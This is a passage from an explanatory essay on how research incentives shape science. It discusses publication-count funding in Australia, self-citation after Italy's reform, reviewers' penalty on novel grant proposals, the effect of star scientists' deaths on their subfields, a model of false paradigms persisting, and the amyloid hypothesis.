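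There is less evidence that citation counts caused science to slow down. Bhattacharya and Packalen's working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, presents its model in diagrams without equations. Its main evidence for the historical claim is that administrators began to use citations widely in the 1970s and research choices in biomedicine became more conservative over the following decades. Fields also grew and competition for grants increased during those decades, and either could have had this effect.

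CRISPR, their other main example, also fits the historical claim poorly. Scientists first noticed this repeating pattern in the DNA of bacteria in 1987, and explored it in relative obscurity for about 20 years before others turned it into a tool for editing genes. This happened after citation counts had become common, so the counts did not prevent it. Scientists may have abandoned similar projects for lack of citations, but we can't learn how many from a history of successes.

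Bhattacharya and Packalen also reject the explanation that good ideas have become harder to find. They note that the physicist Albert Michelson said in 1894 that scientists had already discovered the most important physical laws, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics. But his mistake doesn't show that discoveries take no more work today, and estimates of research productivity by Bloom and colleagues suggest that they take more in several industries.

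Their model also concerns new ideas, but a central problem can be old. Fusion researchers have known for decades what a power plant must do. If building one requires an idea that nobody has explored, citation counts make it less likely that someone will explore it. If it mostly requires years of difficult engineering, paper counts would discourage that work because it yields few papers per year, even if novel work were cited immediately.

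### Australian universities and payment by the paper

Australia added publications to its university funding formula in 1995, which gave researchers one of the few chances to observe the effects of rewarding publication counts. In *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, Butler (2004) calculated that each publication earned a university 761 Australian dollars in 1996 and 3,307 in 2002. A book counted as five articles, but the formula ignored quality, so an article in *Nature* earned no more than one in an obscure journal. A university would therefore receive three times as much if a chemist split one study into three articles.

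Butler sorted the journals in a large citation database into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles. She then compared Australian universities' share of the papers in each group before and after the change, from 1989–93 to 1996–2000:

| Journals, by average citations | Growth in Australian universities' share |
|---|---|
| Top quarter | 28% |
| Second quarter | 15% |
| Third quarter | 55% |
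| Bottom quarter | 100% |

Other explanations for this growth do not fit well. Australia's hospitals, government laboratories and national research agency, CSIRO, received no money under the formula, and their output shows no similar turning point. New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers rose no faster than before. This is fairly good evidence that universities and their researchers responded to the reward.

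It is much less certain that the research got worse. Butler's earlier article, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), reported that Australia had fallen from sixth to tenth among 11 developed countries in citation impact, a measure of how often other papers cite a country's work. Such a fall can occur even while good work increases. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers with 10 citations each and 100 with 2 each, an average of 6. If it then publishes 120 of the first kind and 200 of the second, the average falls to 5, even though total citations rise by a third.

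Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) reject even this milder reading in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* They repeated Butler's analysis with data covering a longer period and concluded that Australia had increased its share of the world's papers and improved the quality of its own. They argue that any effect the funding had on quality was positive.

The timing is also a problem for Butler's account. Australia fell from sixth to tenth place between 1988 and 1993, before publications entered the formula. According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), Butler replied that universities knew about the policy and had started to adapt before it took effect. They may have, since they began sending the government details of their publications in 1993, but that can hardly explain a decline that started in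 1988. She also objected, fairly, to treating a paper in a lesser journal as a poor paper, but this objection weakens the claim that her figures show falling quality.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. According to *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023), regions that publish more also tend to do well on citation impact, as van den Besselaar and colleagues would expect, but journal prestige may follow a different pattern. Butler's table covers the journals in which papers appeared, so she and her critics could both be partly right.

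Norway's experience suggests that the details of a funding formula matter. Like Australia, Norway paid universities for publications, but it paid more for those in its higher tier of journals and publishers. *Science of science* (2022) describes a comparison of the two countries that found no decline in impact in Norway and no shift towards journals with less impact. Such a formula removes the reason to prefer an easy journal, but it gives researchers no reason to choose a hard problem over an easy one that a good journal will publish. Nobody in the Australian dispute measured whether researchers had changed the questions they studied.

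### Self-citation after the Italian reform

Italy's reform applied the counts much more directly to individual scientists. Anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor must first obtain a national qualification. In the natural sciences and engineering, the evaluation agency ANVUR sets thresholds for journal articles, citations and the h-index. At first, each threshold was the median among professors who already held that rank, and a candidate had to exceed two of the three. A committee then made the final decision.

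ANVUR counts self-citations, so a candidate who cites her own papers raises both her citation count and her h-index. Because she needs to exceed the median professor on only two measures, she can pass without publishing more articles than the median professor.

Baccini and colleagues looked for the effect in the citations of whole countries. They defined a country's inwardness as

inwardness = citations from the same country / all citations × 100

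A country's inwardness is the share of citations to its papers that come from papers with an author from that country. Italy's was about 20.6% in 2000. This measure also picks up citation clubs, which a check on individual self-citation would miss. Baccini and colleagues compared Italy with the other members of the G10 group of wealthy countries from 2000 to 2016. Inwardness rose slowly in every country, but Italy's trend changed after 2011, when the new rules came in, and Italy ended up with the highest inwardness in the group.

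Baccini and colleagues think widespread strategic citation is the most likely cause of the rise. International collaboration would be an innocent explanation, because when Italian and French scientists write a paper together, later citations from France count as home citations for Italy too. But Italy had the lowest rate of international collaboration in the group, which makes this explanation unlikely.

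Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) followed more than 15,000 professors in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*. They counted a self-citation only when a scientist cited her own paper. Many earlier studies also counted citations by co-authors, a method that gave one Italian researcher a self-citation rate of 92% when the true figure was below 25%. After adjusting for each professor's number of papers, co-authors and other characteristics, Abramo and colleagues found that self-citation rates rose by an average of 9.5% after the reform. The increase appeared in every discipline and rank, and its size depended on how much a professor stood to gain from the qualification.

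That last result is the best reason to think the incentive caused the rise, because a general change in citing habits would not obviously follow people's career needs. But Abramo and colleagues note that professors who know their citations will be counted may take more care to credit their own relevant work, so the rise isn't proof of cheating.

In *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) dispute that there was a surge at all. Among the world's 100,000 most cited scientists, about 2,000 of them Italian, they found no significant problem with self-citation in Italy. They also credit the evaluations with raising the impact of Italian research, because Italy kept its place on the list while other countries lost ground. But scientists at this level had little trouble passing a threshold set at the median, so they had little reason to inflate their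 numbers. The pressure was on people seeking a first professorship or a promotion. D'Antuono and Ciavarella themselves suggest that evaluators exclude self-citations because of the "noise introduced by the young researchers".

The Italian evidence is therefore strong evidence that scientists changed how they cite when their careers depended on it. It provides little information about what they chose to study, because professors can add references to a paper on any subject, including the central problem of their field.

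### The case for counting

Defenders of counts usually compare them with what committees did before. One aim of Italy's reformers was to stop weak candidates from becoming professors. A senior professor who controls an appointment can praise a protégé's work however poor it is, but he can't easily add 40 papers to her record. When the threshold is published, a candidate without powerful friends also knows what she has to achieve, and she can point to her numbers if a committee passes her over. In countries where a few prestigious universities supply most new professors, a long publication list may be the best argument a candidate from elsewhere has.

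Counts also save evaluators time. Experienced scientists can spend only so long judging each other before their own research suffers, which Butler gives as one reason numerical indicators have spread. Without counts, committees would have no more time for careful reading and might instead rely on the name of a candidate's university or supervisor.

This defence is strongest for a minimum threshold, which keeps out people who have published almost nothing. It is weaker when committees rank everyone above the threshold by the same numbers, because every extra paper then improves a candidate's chances. Powerful scientists can also hand out citations as favours. A reviewer can press authors to cite a protégé's papers, and a group of scientists who agree to cite one another can lift all its members over a threshold. The studies of self-citation didn't compare the later work of professors appointed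 before and after the Italian reform, which would be necessary to find out whether it reduced favouritism.

Australian universities defended the counting of publications. In 1999 the government proposed to remove publications from its research funding formula, because counting them seemed to have increased volume at the expense of quality. The vice-chancellors' committee, which represented all 36 universities with a share of the money, objected that no other measure of quality could replace them, and the government gave way. Publications notionally determined 10% of the money each university received from the main research fund, but they accounted for more than that at over half of the universities, particularly the smaller ones, and for more than 40% at one. At the older research universities the share was mostly 10% or less. Counting papers thus helped institutions with less outside research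 income, though one of these, Central Queensland University, told a later government review that it spent more on collecting and checking its publication records than it earned from them.

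## How grant reviewers score novel proposals

Scientists usually have to convince reviewers that a project deserves funding before they can publish anything from it. Scientists have long complained that reviewers prefer familiar ideas. If that is true, a field could keep rejecting the unusual proposals needed to solve its central problem while publishing plenty of other work.

A novelty penalty is the lower score a proposal receives for departing from existing work, compared with an equally good proposal that doesn't. The penalty is hard to measure because nobody knows how good proposals really are when reviewers score them.

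### From several scores to a funding line

A funder has to turn several opinions of each proposal into one ranking. According to *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), NIH bases most decisions on a simple average of the scores from a committee of 25 to 50 members. NIH institutes generally fund proposals in order of score until the money runs out, and the score of the last funded proposal is the funding line.

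Suppose five reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 10, with 10 the best, and the funder can afford only 15 of 100 proposals, which puts the cutoff at an average score of 8. A proposal with four 9s and one 3 averages 7.8 and is not funded. If the funder could afford 50, the cutoff might be 6.5, and the same proposal would be funded.

A high funding cutoff also gives a critic more power than an enthusiast. If four reviewers give a proposal 8, the fifth can raise its average only to 8.4 by giving it a 10, but can lower it to 6.6 by giving it a 1. In a committee of 30, a single low score matters much less, unless the critic persuades others to lower their scores.

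Boudreau and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 33% and 48% of scientists whose first grant application is rejected stop working on that line of research.

### An experiment with 150 proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* describes an experiment that Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for ideas about a disease of the endocrine system, which produces hormones. The call did not specify an existing line of research, so that applicants could approach the disease from any direction. Each applicant worked alone and described a hypothesis in about six pages. Twelve winners would receive $2,500 each, and their ideas would shape a second round with $1 million in grants.

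The organisers received 150 proposals and invited 180 of the school's most published researchers to review them. A third had published on the disease, a third had only written a paper with someone who had, and a third had no connection to the disease. The 142 who took part had published an average of 101 papers each. Each reviewed 15 randomly chosen proposals, for a total of 2,130 reviews, or about 14 per proposal. Reviewers knew neither the applicants' names nor each other's, and scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on patients, care or research.

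To measure novelty without asking for anyone's opinion, Boudreau and his co-authors used the keywords with which American medical librarians index research papers. A trained librarian gave each proposal about 12 of them. The researchers then looked up every pair of keywords in PubMed, a database of more than 20 million papers, to see whether any earlier paper had combined them:

novelty = pairs that no earlier paper combined / all pairs of keywords

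A proposal's novelty score is the percentage of its keyword pairs that are new. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 6 of them are new, it scores about 9%. The highest score in the competition was 47%, and about a tenth of proposals scored zero. This method would miss an idea so new that librarians have no keyword for it, and it would count a pointless combination as novel.

### How large the penalty is

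The 2012 working paper and the 2016 article use the same competition but calculate the penalty differently, so their figures can't be compared directly:

| | Working paper, 2012 | Article, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind the main estimate | All 2,130 pairs | 689 pairs, from applicants inside the university |
| Scale for novelty | Share of new keyword pairs | Rank from least to most novel |
| Penalty | 0.24 points for one standard deviation more novelty | 2.67 points from the least to the most novel |
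| Shape | Close to a straight line, slightly steeper at high novelty | Scores first rise with novelty, then fall, mainly among the most novel fifth |
| Test of feasibility | Explains 23% of the penalty | None |

Many proposals had similar average scores, so a difference of a quarter of a point could change a proposal's rank. In the working paper's simulation, making a proposal one standard deviation more novel lowered its rank by an average of 6.8 places out of 150, or 4.5 percentiles. Eight of the top ten proposals would have dropped by at least one place.

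The 2016 figure is much larger, but it depends on statistical adjustments. Without them, the most novel proposals scored only 0.25 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.20), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap grows to 2.67 points after Boudreau and colleagues adjust for the applicant's publications and citations, the proposal's topics and number of keywords, and details such as whether it had an introduction.

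A penalty for novelty can be real even if it appears only after adjustment. In the 2012 data, proposals with more keywords tended to be more novel and also received higher scores, which hid part of the penalty. When Boudreau and his co-authors added further measures of the applicants' records, the penalty grew slightly, to 3.10 points. They would expect it to shrink if hidden differences in quality were causing it.

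The sample is small, though. With about 14 reviewers per proposal, the 689 pairs cover roughly 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth may contain only about ten. Adjusting for many variables can account for most of the differences between 50 proposals even if those variables have little to do with quality. The 2012 estimate uses all the proposals and fewer adjustments and still shows a penalty, so some penalty probably existed in this competition, but its size is uncertain.

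The organisers had also encouraged "out of the box" proposals, and Boudreau and colleagues point out that reviewers saw these messages too. Reviewers who hadn't seen them might have been harsher.

### Closeness, rivalry and feasibility

Reviewers in this experiment gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, which might surprise scientists who suspect them of favouritism. Reviewers who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. Boudreau and his co-authors also compared keywords from each reviewer's past work with those of each proposal. Scores were 0.86 points higher for the most distant match than for the closest, even after they allowed for each proposal's average score and each reviewer's general strictness.

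The finding that reviewers give lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise is more secure than the novelty penalty. The organisers assigned reviewers at random, so the same proposal went to both close and distant reviewers, and its quality can't explain why the close ones scored it lower. Boudreau and his co-authors think specialists notice more flaws. If only the closest specialist had scored each proposal, its rank would have changed by about 32 places on average, so the choice of reviewers could matter more than a moderate difference in novelty.

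A reviewer's closeness and a proposal's novelty seem to affect scores separately. When the researchers included both in one calculation, the novelty penalty barely changed. They also found no sign that close reviewers penalized novelty more than distant reviewers did, as they might if they were rivals protecting their own approach.

The most obvious innocent explanation for the penalty is that reviewers doubt novel proposals are feasible. For the working paper, Boudreau and colleagues used a second score, in which each reviewer rated a proposal's feasibility from 1 to 10. When they compared proposals that a reviewer considered equally feasible, the penalty fell from 2.21 to 1.70 points per unit of novelty, a 23% reduction.

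That leaves most of the penalty unexplained, but the test is rough. It could overstate the importance of feasibility, because a reviewer who dislikes a proposal may also mark it down for feasibility, or understate it, because a single score may miss some of the reviewer's doubts. The 2016 article doesn't include this test, so the 23% may not apply to its larger estimate.

Boudreau and his co-authors instead favor the explanation that experts misread new ideas because they judge them by mental models built for old ones. They reached this explanation mostly by ruling out alternatives. They did not ask reviewers how they had understood the proposals or check whether the reviewers had made mistakes.

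### What reviewers do when they see other scores

On many panels, reviewers learn each other's opinions before they settle on a score. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested the effect of this with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals in two competitions run by an American medical school. The first competition offered prizes of up to $1,000 for problems that computational analysis might help solve, and the second offered five grants of up to $50,000 for research on microbes in the human body.

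Each reviewer scored a proposal and then saw a range of scores, such as 1–3 or 7–9, that appeared to come from other experts. Lane and her co-authors had made up these scores, which therefore carried no information about the proposal. The reviewer could then change the original score.

Reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by 0.73 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.46. Those who saw scores in the same range as their own hardly changed theirs. In a small control group, reviewers saw only their own scores again, and none changed them.

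Part of this difference may come from the scale. A reviewer who has given the top score can only be shown lower ones, and she has plenty of room to lower her own. Lane and her co-authors therefore repeated the analysis with only the middle scores, where reviewers could be shown either higher or lower ones. In the simplest version, lower and higher scores moved reviewers by nearly equal amounts, 0.63 and 0.56 points. When they compared several reviews by the same person, the gap widened to 0.91 against 0.51, but the margins of error were much larger. The evidence that lower scores weigh more is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

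The explanations that Lane and her co-authors collected from reviewers in the second competition suggest why criticism might weigh more. When reviewers had seen scores lower than their own, 85% of their comments discussed the merits of the proposal, such as its design or likely impact, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. The remaining comments mostly said that the reviewer was confident in her judgement or agreed with the others. One reviewer gave a proposal 5, saw scores of 1–3 and came down to 3, explaining that the applicants had no plan to control for a factor that could distort their results. Reviewers who see lower scores seem to go back to the proposal to look for faults, and nearly every proposal has some.

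Lane and colleagues suggest several reasons for this habit. Scientists learn to show expertise by criticising, and reviewers may fear looking careless if they miss a problem. Reviewers of finished papers are supposed to look for faults, and they may do the same with proposals, whose strengths are still uncertain. Giving low scores more weight may also be reasonable. If specialists are stricter, as they were in Boudreau's experiment, a low score is more likely to come from someone who knows the subject.

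Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 8 and 4, an average of 6. If each then sees the other's score and adjusts their own by the average amounts in Lane's experiments, the scores become 7.27 and 4.46, and the average falls to about 5.9. This drop would matter only for proposals close to the funding line.

Lane and her co-authors call a decision conservative if it favors projects with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. Their main comparison doesn't separate novel proposals from ordinary ones. Sharing scores would hurt novel proposals most if reviewers disagreed more about them than about others, but in Boudreau's experiment, scores for the most novel fifth of proposals were no more spread out than scores for the rest. So it isn't clear that panel discussion adds to the novelty penalty.

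### Where reviewers favour novelty

Reviewers don't penalise novelty everywhere. Teplitskiy and colleagues studied submissions to 49 journals and found that papers with more unusual combinations of references were more likely to be accepted. Journal reviewers might welcome an idea that a grant panel would have refused to fund, because they can see whether it worked, while the panel would have had to guess. But journals also don't receive papers from unusual projects that failed or were never funded.

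Grant reviewers can favour novelty too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites Diogo Machado's 2026 study of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that humans had rated as more novel, but the language model GPT-4o was not. This is a reason for caution about letting such a model select proposals, and the same concern arises when software reviews papers.

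The Austrian result doesn't necessarily contradict Boudreau's, because the two studies measure novelty differently. Someone who likes a proposal may rate it as novel partly for that reason, so novelty ratings could be linked to selection even if reviewers didn't care about new ideas. Measuring novelty by keyword pairs avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish an exciting combination from an odd one. The most convincing comparison would apply both measures to the same proposals.

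Funders' instructions may also affect how reviewers score novel proposals. Boudreau's reviewers scored likely impact, with no separate reward for originality. The Swedish Medical Research Council's 1994 scale, which *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reproduces, reserved the top mark of 4 for a clear and original research question but gave only 1 to a question out of line with the current research frontier. The same unusual question could therefore get a 4 from a sympathetic reviewer and a 1 from a sceptical one.

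A funder may list novelty among its criteria without knowing how much it counts in practice. Kolarz and Machado (2025), in *Inside the Funding Process*, faced this difficulty when they evaluated the Austrian Science Fund's Emerging Fields programme, and used generative AI to analyse the written reviews.

Another difference is whether reviewers know who is applying. NIH reviewers do, and they discuss proposals together in committee. Boudreau and colleagues found that close reviewers are stricter, but they acknowledge that the economist Danielle Li found the opposite at NIH, where committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members' work. Li also found that committees judged these proposals more accurately, so familiarity may bring both favouritism and better information. An established scientist may also be able to use her reputation to win support for a strange idea, which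 she could not do under blind review.

### How applicants might respond

If reviewers penalise unusual proposals, applicants have reason to write more conventional ones. Boudreau's experiment can't show whether applicants do this, because it includes only submitted ideas.

A study of language-model use in research proposals, published in August 2026, covered 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from NIH and the National Science Foundation between 2021 and 2025 (Times Higher Education, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*, 2026). Proposals that showed more signs of language-model use were less distinctive, and NIH was more likely to fund them (Northwestern University, *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds*, 2026).

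More generic proposals did better at NIH, which fits a preference for familiar proposals, but the researchers say they can only speculate about the reason. A language model may make a proposal clearer, and reviewers may reward that. Rewriting with a model can also make a project sound more conventional without changing the science. Whatever the reason, applicants may learn to write more generic proposals.

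### When a lower score could be correct

Novel projects may deserve lower scores if they fail more often. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study of patents in which Lee Fleming found that new combinations of technologies were less successful on average, but that their results varied more and included more breakthroughs. Reviewers may have learned from experience that most unusual ideas disappoint, and Boudreau and his colleagues concede that they can't rule this out.

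Such a score can be accurate and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a safe project has an 80% chance of producing a result worth 10, an average value of 8, while a novel project has a 10% chance of producing a result worth 60, an average value of 6. A reviewer who scores proposals by average value is right to prefer the safe one, and funding ten safe projects will, on average, produce more total value than funding ten novel ones.

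But suppose the field's central problem can be solved only by a result worth 60, and no number of smaller results adds up to one. Ten safe projects then have no chance of solving it. If ten novel projects each have an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Reviewers who score proposals one at a time can't see this advantage, because it appears only when the projects are considered together. The funder would have to decide in advance how much of its budget to spend on novel projects.

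If the novel project's result were worth 100 instead of 60, the project would be worth 10 on average, and reviewers would be wrong to score it below the safe project. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would need to know what the low-scoring novel proposals would have achieved. Boudreau and his co-authors compared scores, not later results, and a funder that pays only for the highest-scoring proposals never learns what the others could have done. To learn that, it would have to fund some of them, perhaps by lottery, and wait several years for the results.

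## Senior researchers and the persistence of established approaches

The scientists who review proposals, edit journals and appoint professors have often built their careers on their field's established approaches. The physicist Max Planck thought such people rarely change their minds. He wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. This idea, often shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time", is now called Planck's principle.

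If Planck was right, a field whose leaders believe in a failing approach could publish for decades without seriously trying another.

### Whether older scientists accept new theories later

A new theory can spread because scientists change their minds or because new scientists replace old ones. Suppose 20 of a field's 100 scientists accept a theory, and twenty years later 80 do. If half of each group retired and all 50 replacements accepted the theory, replacement explains the rise from 20 to 60. The other 20 supporters must be scientists who changed their minds.

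Planck's principle implies that few older scientists accept new theories. In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this with the reception of Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Hektoen International, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on acceptance. Other summaries report a minor influence. Age was also a weak factor in whether historians took up cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

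These results count against Planck's principle as a claim about age. But all three ideas won fairly widespread acceptance, so the tests leave out any good theory that older scientists managed to stop. The tests also cover people already in the field, whereas an established leader might do more harm by discouraging others from entering it.

### 452 deaths in the life sciences

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for this second effect. They began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61, and 185 died suddenly.

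To find out what happened to a star's area of research, Azoulay and colleagues had to define that area without relying on citations or collaborations. They took each paper from the star's last five years on which the star was last author, the position usually given to the head of a laboratory. For each one, they used a PubMed search tool to find papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, and they counted each resulting set as one subfield. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in the period, so he had 12 subfields. For one of them, the search returned 72 related papers.

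The 452 stars who died had 3,076 subfields. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 subfields around papers by stars who were still alive. Each comparison paper had appeared in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, with a similar number of authors and citations, and the two stars' ages differed by no more than five years. The two groups of subfields followed similar trends before the deaths, so Azoulay and colleagues could use difference-in-differences, the method from the Howard Hughes study, to compare how they changed afterwards.

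Their statistical model gives a coefficient b for the effect of a death, which converts to a percentage by

change = 100 × (eᵇ − 1)

The number of papers in the subfield by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% (b = −0.232), while the number by scientists who had never written a paper with the star rose by 8.6% (b = 0.082). Neither figure includes the star's own papers.

Former co-authors wrote only about 11% of the papers in these subfields. For every 100 papers, their output would fall from 11 to about 9, while everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total would grow by roughly 5%, which matches the overall estimate of 5.2%, though that estimate is imprecise. The rise is relative, because activity in both groups of subfields was already declining by the time of the deaths, and papers by people outside the star's circle declined more slowly where the star had died.

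The extra papers were cited unusually often. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most cited 1% in biomedicine rose by 38%, and the number in the next 4% rose by 26%. The number in the bottom three quarters did not clearly change.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its mainstream questions using recent ideas from outside it. The growth was in papers that cited no other work in the subfield. There was no evidence on the CD index, a disputed measure of disruption, that these papers overturned earlier work.

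The timing of a death is close to random, especially when it is sudden, so the study by Azoulay and colleagues is strong evidence that a leader's presence affects what other researchers choose to study. It is weaker evidence that the leader holds back progress on a field's central problem, because they did not measure whether any subfield solved its main problem sooner.

The earlier working paper, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2015), gives another reason for caution. The newcomers did not publish more in total after the star's death, because they wrote less in other subfields when they moved into the star's, and nobody knows what the other subfields lost.

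The working paper also complicates the link to Planck. Most of the effect came from the deaths of younger stars, while the effect for older stars was small and uncertain. Subfields grew most where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years before death. So a leader's age may matter less than whether she still dominates a subfield after her best work there is done.

### Why outsiders stayed away

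Few of the stars were in a position to block their rivals' grants or papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH's grant review panels, and another three edited journals.

Azoulay and colleagues instead suggest that outsiders did not want to challenge a famous scientist on her own subject. To investigate, they split the subfields in half by various characteristics and estimated the effect of a death in each half:

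| Characteristic | Change in non-collaborators' papers, lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers to one another | +22% | +7% |
| Tendency of its authors to form closed groups | +14% | +7% |
| Co-authors on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |
| Co-authors' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

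The first two rows fit the idea that stars deter newcomers, since the death of a more eminent star brought in more of them. The other rows cover only the subfields of the most cited stars. They suggest that a close-knit group of former collaborators can keep outsiders away even after the star has died, particularly if its members help decide who gets grants.

These comparisons are less reliable than the main result. Even if the deaths were random, tight-knit subfields can differ from loose ones in many other ways, and most of the differences between the halves could be due to chance. The estimate of −8% is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Publication records also don't show why outsiders stayed away. An outsider may have feared a hostile review, or thought the star would get to the best results first. In the second case, staying away was sensible, and her time may have been better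 used elsewhere.

In a plain-language summary of the research, Azoulay and Graff Zivin conclude that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". They also see benefits in gatekeeping. A new field may progress faster if its members share assumptions and methods, and the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take the risks needed to found one. The newcomers who replaced the stars were unusually likely to become stars later.

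### How a false theory can keep winning

Deterrence affects who enters a subfield, and senior scientists also decide who stays. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) show in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* how a slight preference for like-minded colleagues could keep a whole field on the wrong theory.

One model of science has two paradigms, or frameworks of theory and method. One describes the world better than the other, but nobody knows which. Tenured professors train students, who adopt their professor's paradigm and never change it. Each student then does some research and comes up for tenure. A randomly chosen tenured professor grants or refuses it, and those who are refused leave science.

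Research based on the better paradigm tends to be better, so a fair evaluator would reject its followers less often. Suppose she rejects a follower of the better paradigm with probability α and a follower of the worse one with probability 1 − β. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the power of a science, by analogy with a statistical test. Power is high when research results make clear which theory is worse and evaluators act on those results.

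Evaluators in the model slightly favour followers of their own paradigm, all by the same proportion ε. Without bias, the probability of refusing tenure to a follower of the better paradigm is α. An evaluator who shares that paradigm lowers this probability to (1 − ε)α, and one who doesn't raises it to (1 + ε)α. Each evaluator's bias multiplies β, the probability of granting tenure to a follower of the worse paradigm, by the same factor as α.

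Suppose α is 50% and ε is 10%. The following chances of tenure come from putting these numbers into the model:

| Power | Professors who hold the better paradigm | Chance of tenure, better paradigm | Chance of tenure, worse paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| 55% | 40% | 49.0% | 45.9% |
| 60% | 10% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

In the first row, students with the better theory do better research and still get tenure less often, because nine evaluators in ten belong to the other side. The better camp therefore shrinks, its students meet even fewer friendly evaluators, and it eventually disappears. If it starts with 40% of the professors, it grows until it takes over. The tipping point is

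σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β) × ε)]

which is about 24% when power is 55%. The last row shows the effect of stronger evidence. Once power exceeds α + ε/(1 + ε), or about 59% here, the better paradigm wins from any starting point above zero. Without bias, it would always win, and weak evidence would only slow it down.

This is a pure selection effect, since no scientist changes her beliefs or her choice of topic. The model supports the claim that favouritism in hiring could hold back a field, but it assumes the favouritism. Akerlof and Michaillat cite earlier studies that found such bias in hiring, peer review and awards, and they say Azoulay's results could have the same cause. The assumption that nobody changes their mind is harder to accept, because many established scientists came to accept evolution and plate tectonics. The model therefore omits one way a field can recover.

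Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the model with four historical cases. In two of them, decisive evidence was missing. Copernicus published his theory that the Earth moves around the Sun in 1543, but belief in it spread rapidly only after Galileo observed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus through a telescope from 1609. In 1887, the Boston lawyer Uriel Crocker argued that an economy could have the capacity to produce more than people were able and willing to buy. Leading economists dismissed or ignored him until the Great Depression and the work of John Maynard Keynes made the idea respectable.

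In the two medical cases, evidence against the standard treatment did not affect who became a senior doctor. In the 1830s, Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients in Paris who were bled early died 76% more often than those who were bled later. A standard textbook still recommended local bloodletting in 1942. Surgeons kept performing radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer, after George Crile reported in 1961 that smaller operations had similar death rates. A randomized trial confirmed this twenty years later. To become breast surgeons, trainees had to show that they could perform the radical operation, even if they doubted it.

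The mastectomy case is an unusually clear example of all three steps by which an incentive stalls a field. The profession rewarded skill at the operation regardless of its benefit, trainees had to learn it to qualify, and patients kept receiving it. But Akerlof and Michaillat chose their cases knowing how the disputes ended, so the cases don't show how often a profession's resistance is a mistake.

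### The amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's disease is a harder case because the dispute about it has not ended. The brains of people with the disease contain plaques of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, the build-up of these fragments starts the disease and the other damage follows. The best early evidence was genetic. Rare mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and people with Down's syndrome, who have an extra copy of the gene for amyloid's precursor protein, often develop the disease early.

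Critics of the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease complain that its supporters denied support to every other idea. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT, a health news site, that scientists with rival theories blamed the field's leaders for rejected grants and papers and for lost chances of promotion. If their accounts are right, an amyloid project was easier to fund than an equally good project on infection or inflammation, and some researchers changed subject or gave up.

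Interviews with disappointed applicants cannot establish how often reviewers marked down rival proposals out of loyalty to the amyloid hypothesis. Most grant applications fail, including those on popular theories, and a reviewer who scores unfamiliar ideas lower may have no loyalty to amyloid. Testing the complaint would require comparing the scores of amyloid proposals with those of rival proposals of similar quality.

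Meanwhile, drugs that targeted amyloid kept failing. Semagacestat, which reduces amyloid production, made patients worse, and its maker stopped the trials in 2010. The antibodies bapineuzumab and solanezumab missed their main goals in 2012. Critics concluded that the amyloid hypothesis was wrong, but its supporters answered that the antibodies had removed too little plaque or that patients had received them too late.

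The argument that the failed drugs removed too little plaque could be an excuse or a fair point. A trial of a drug that leaves most of the plaque in place cannot show whether removing plaque helps. In Akerlof and Michaillat's terms, such trials had low power. Verubecestat's failure was harder to excuse this way, because the drug sharply reduced amyloid production and patients still did no better.

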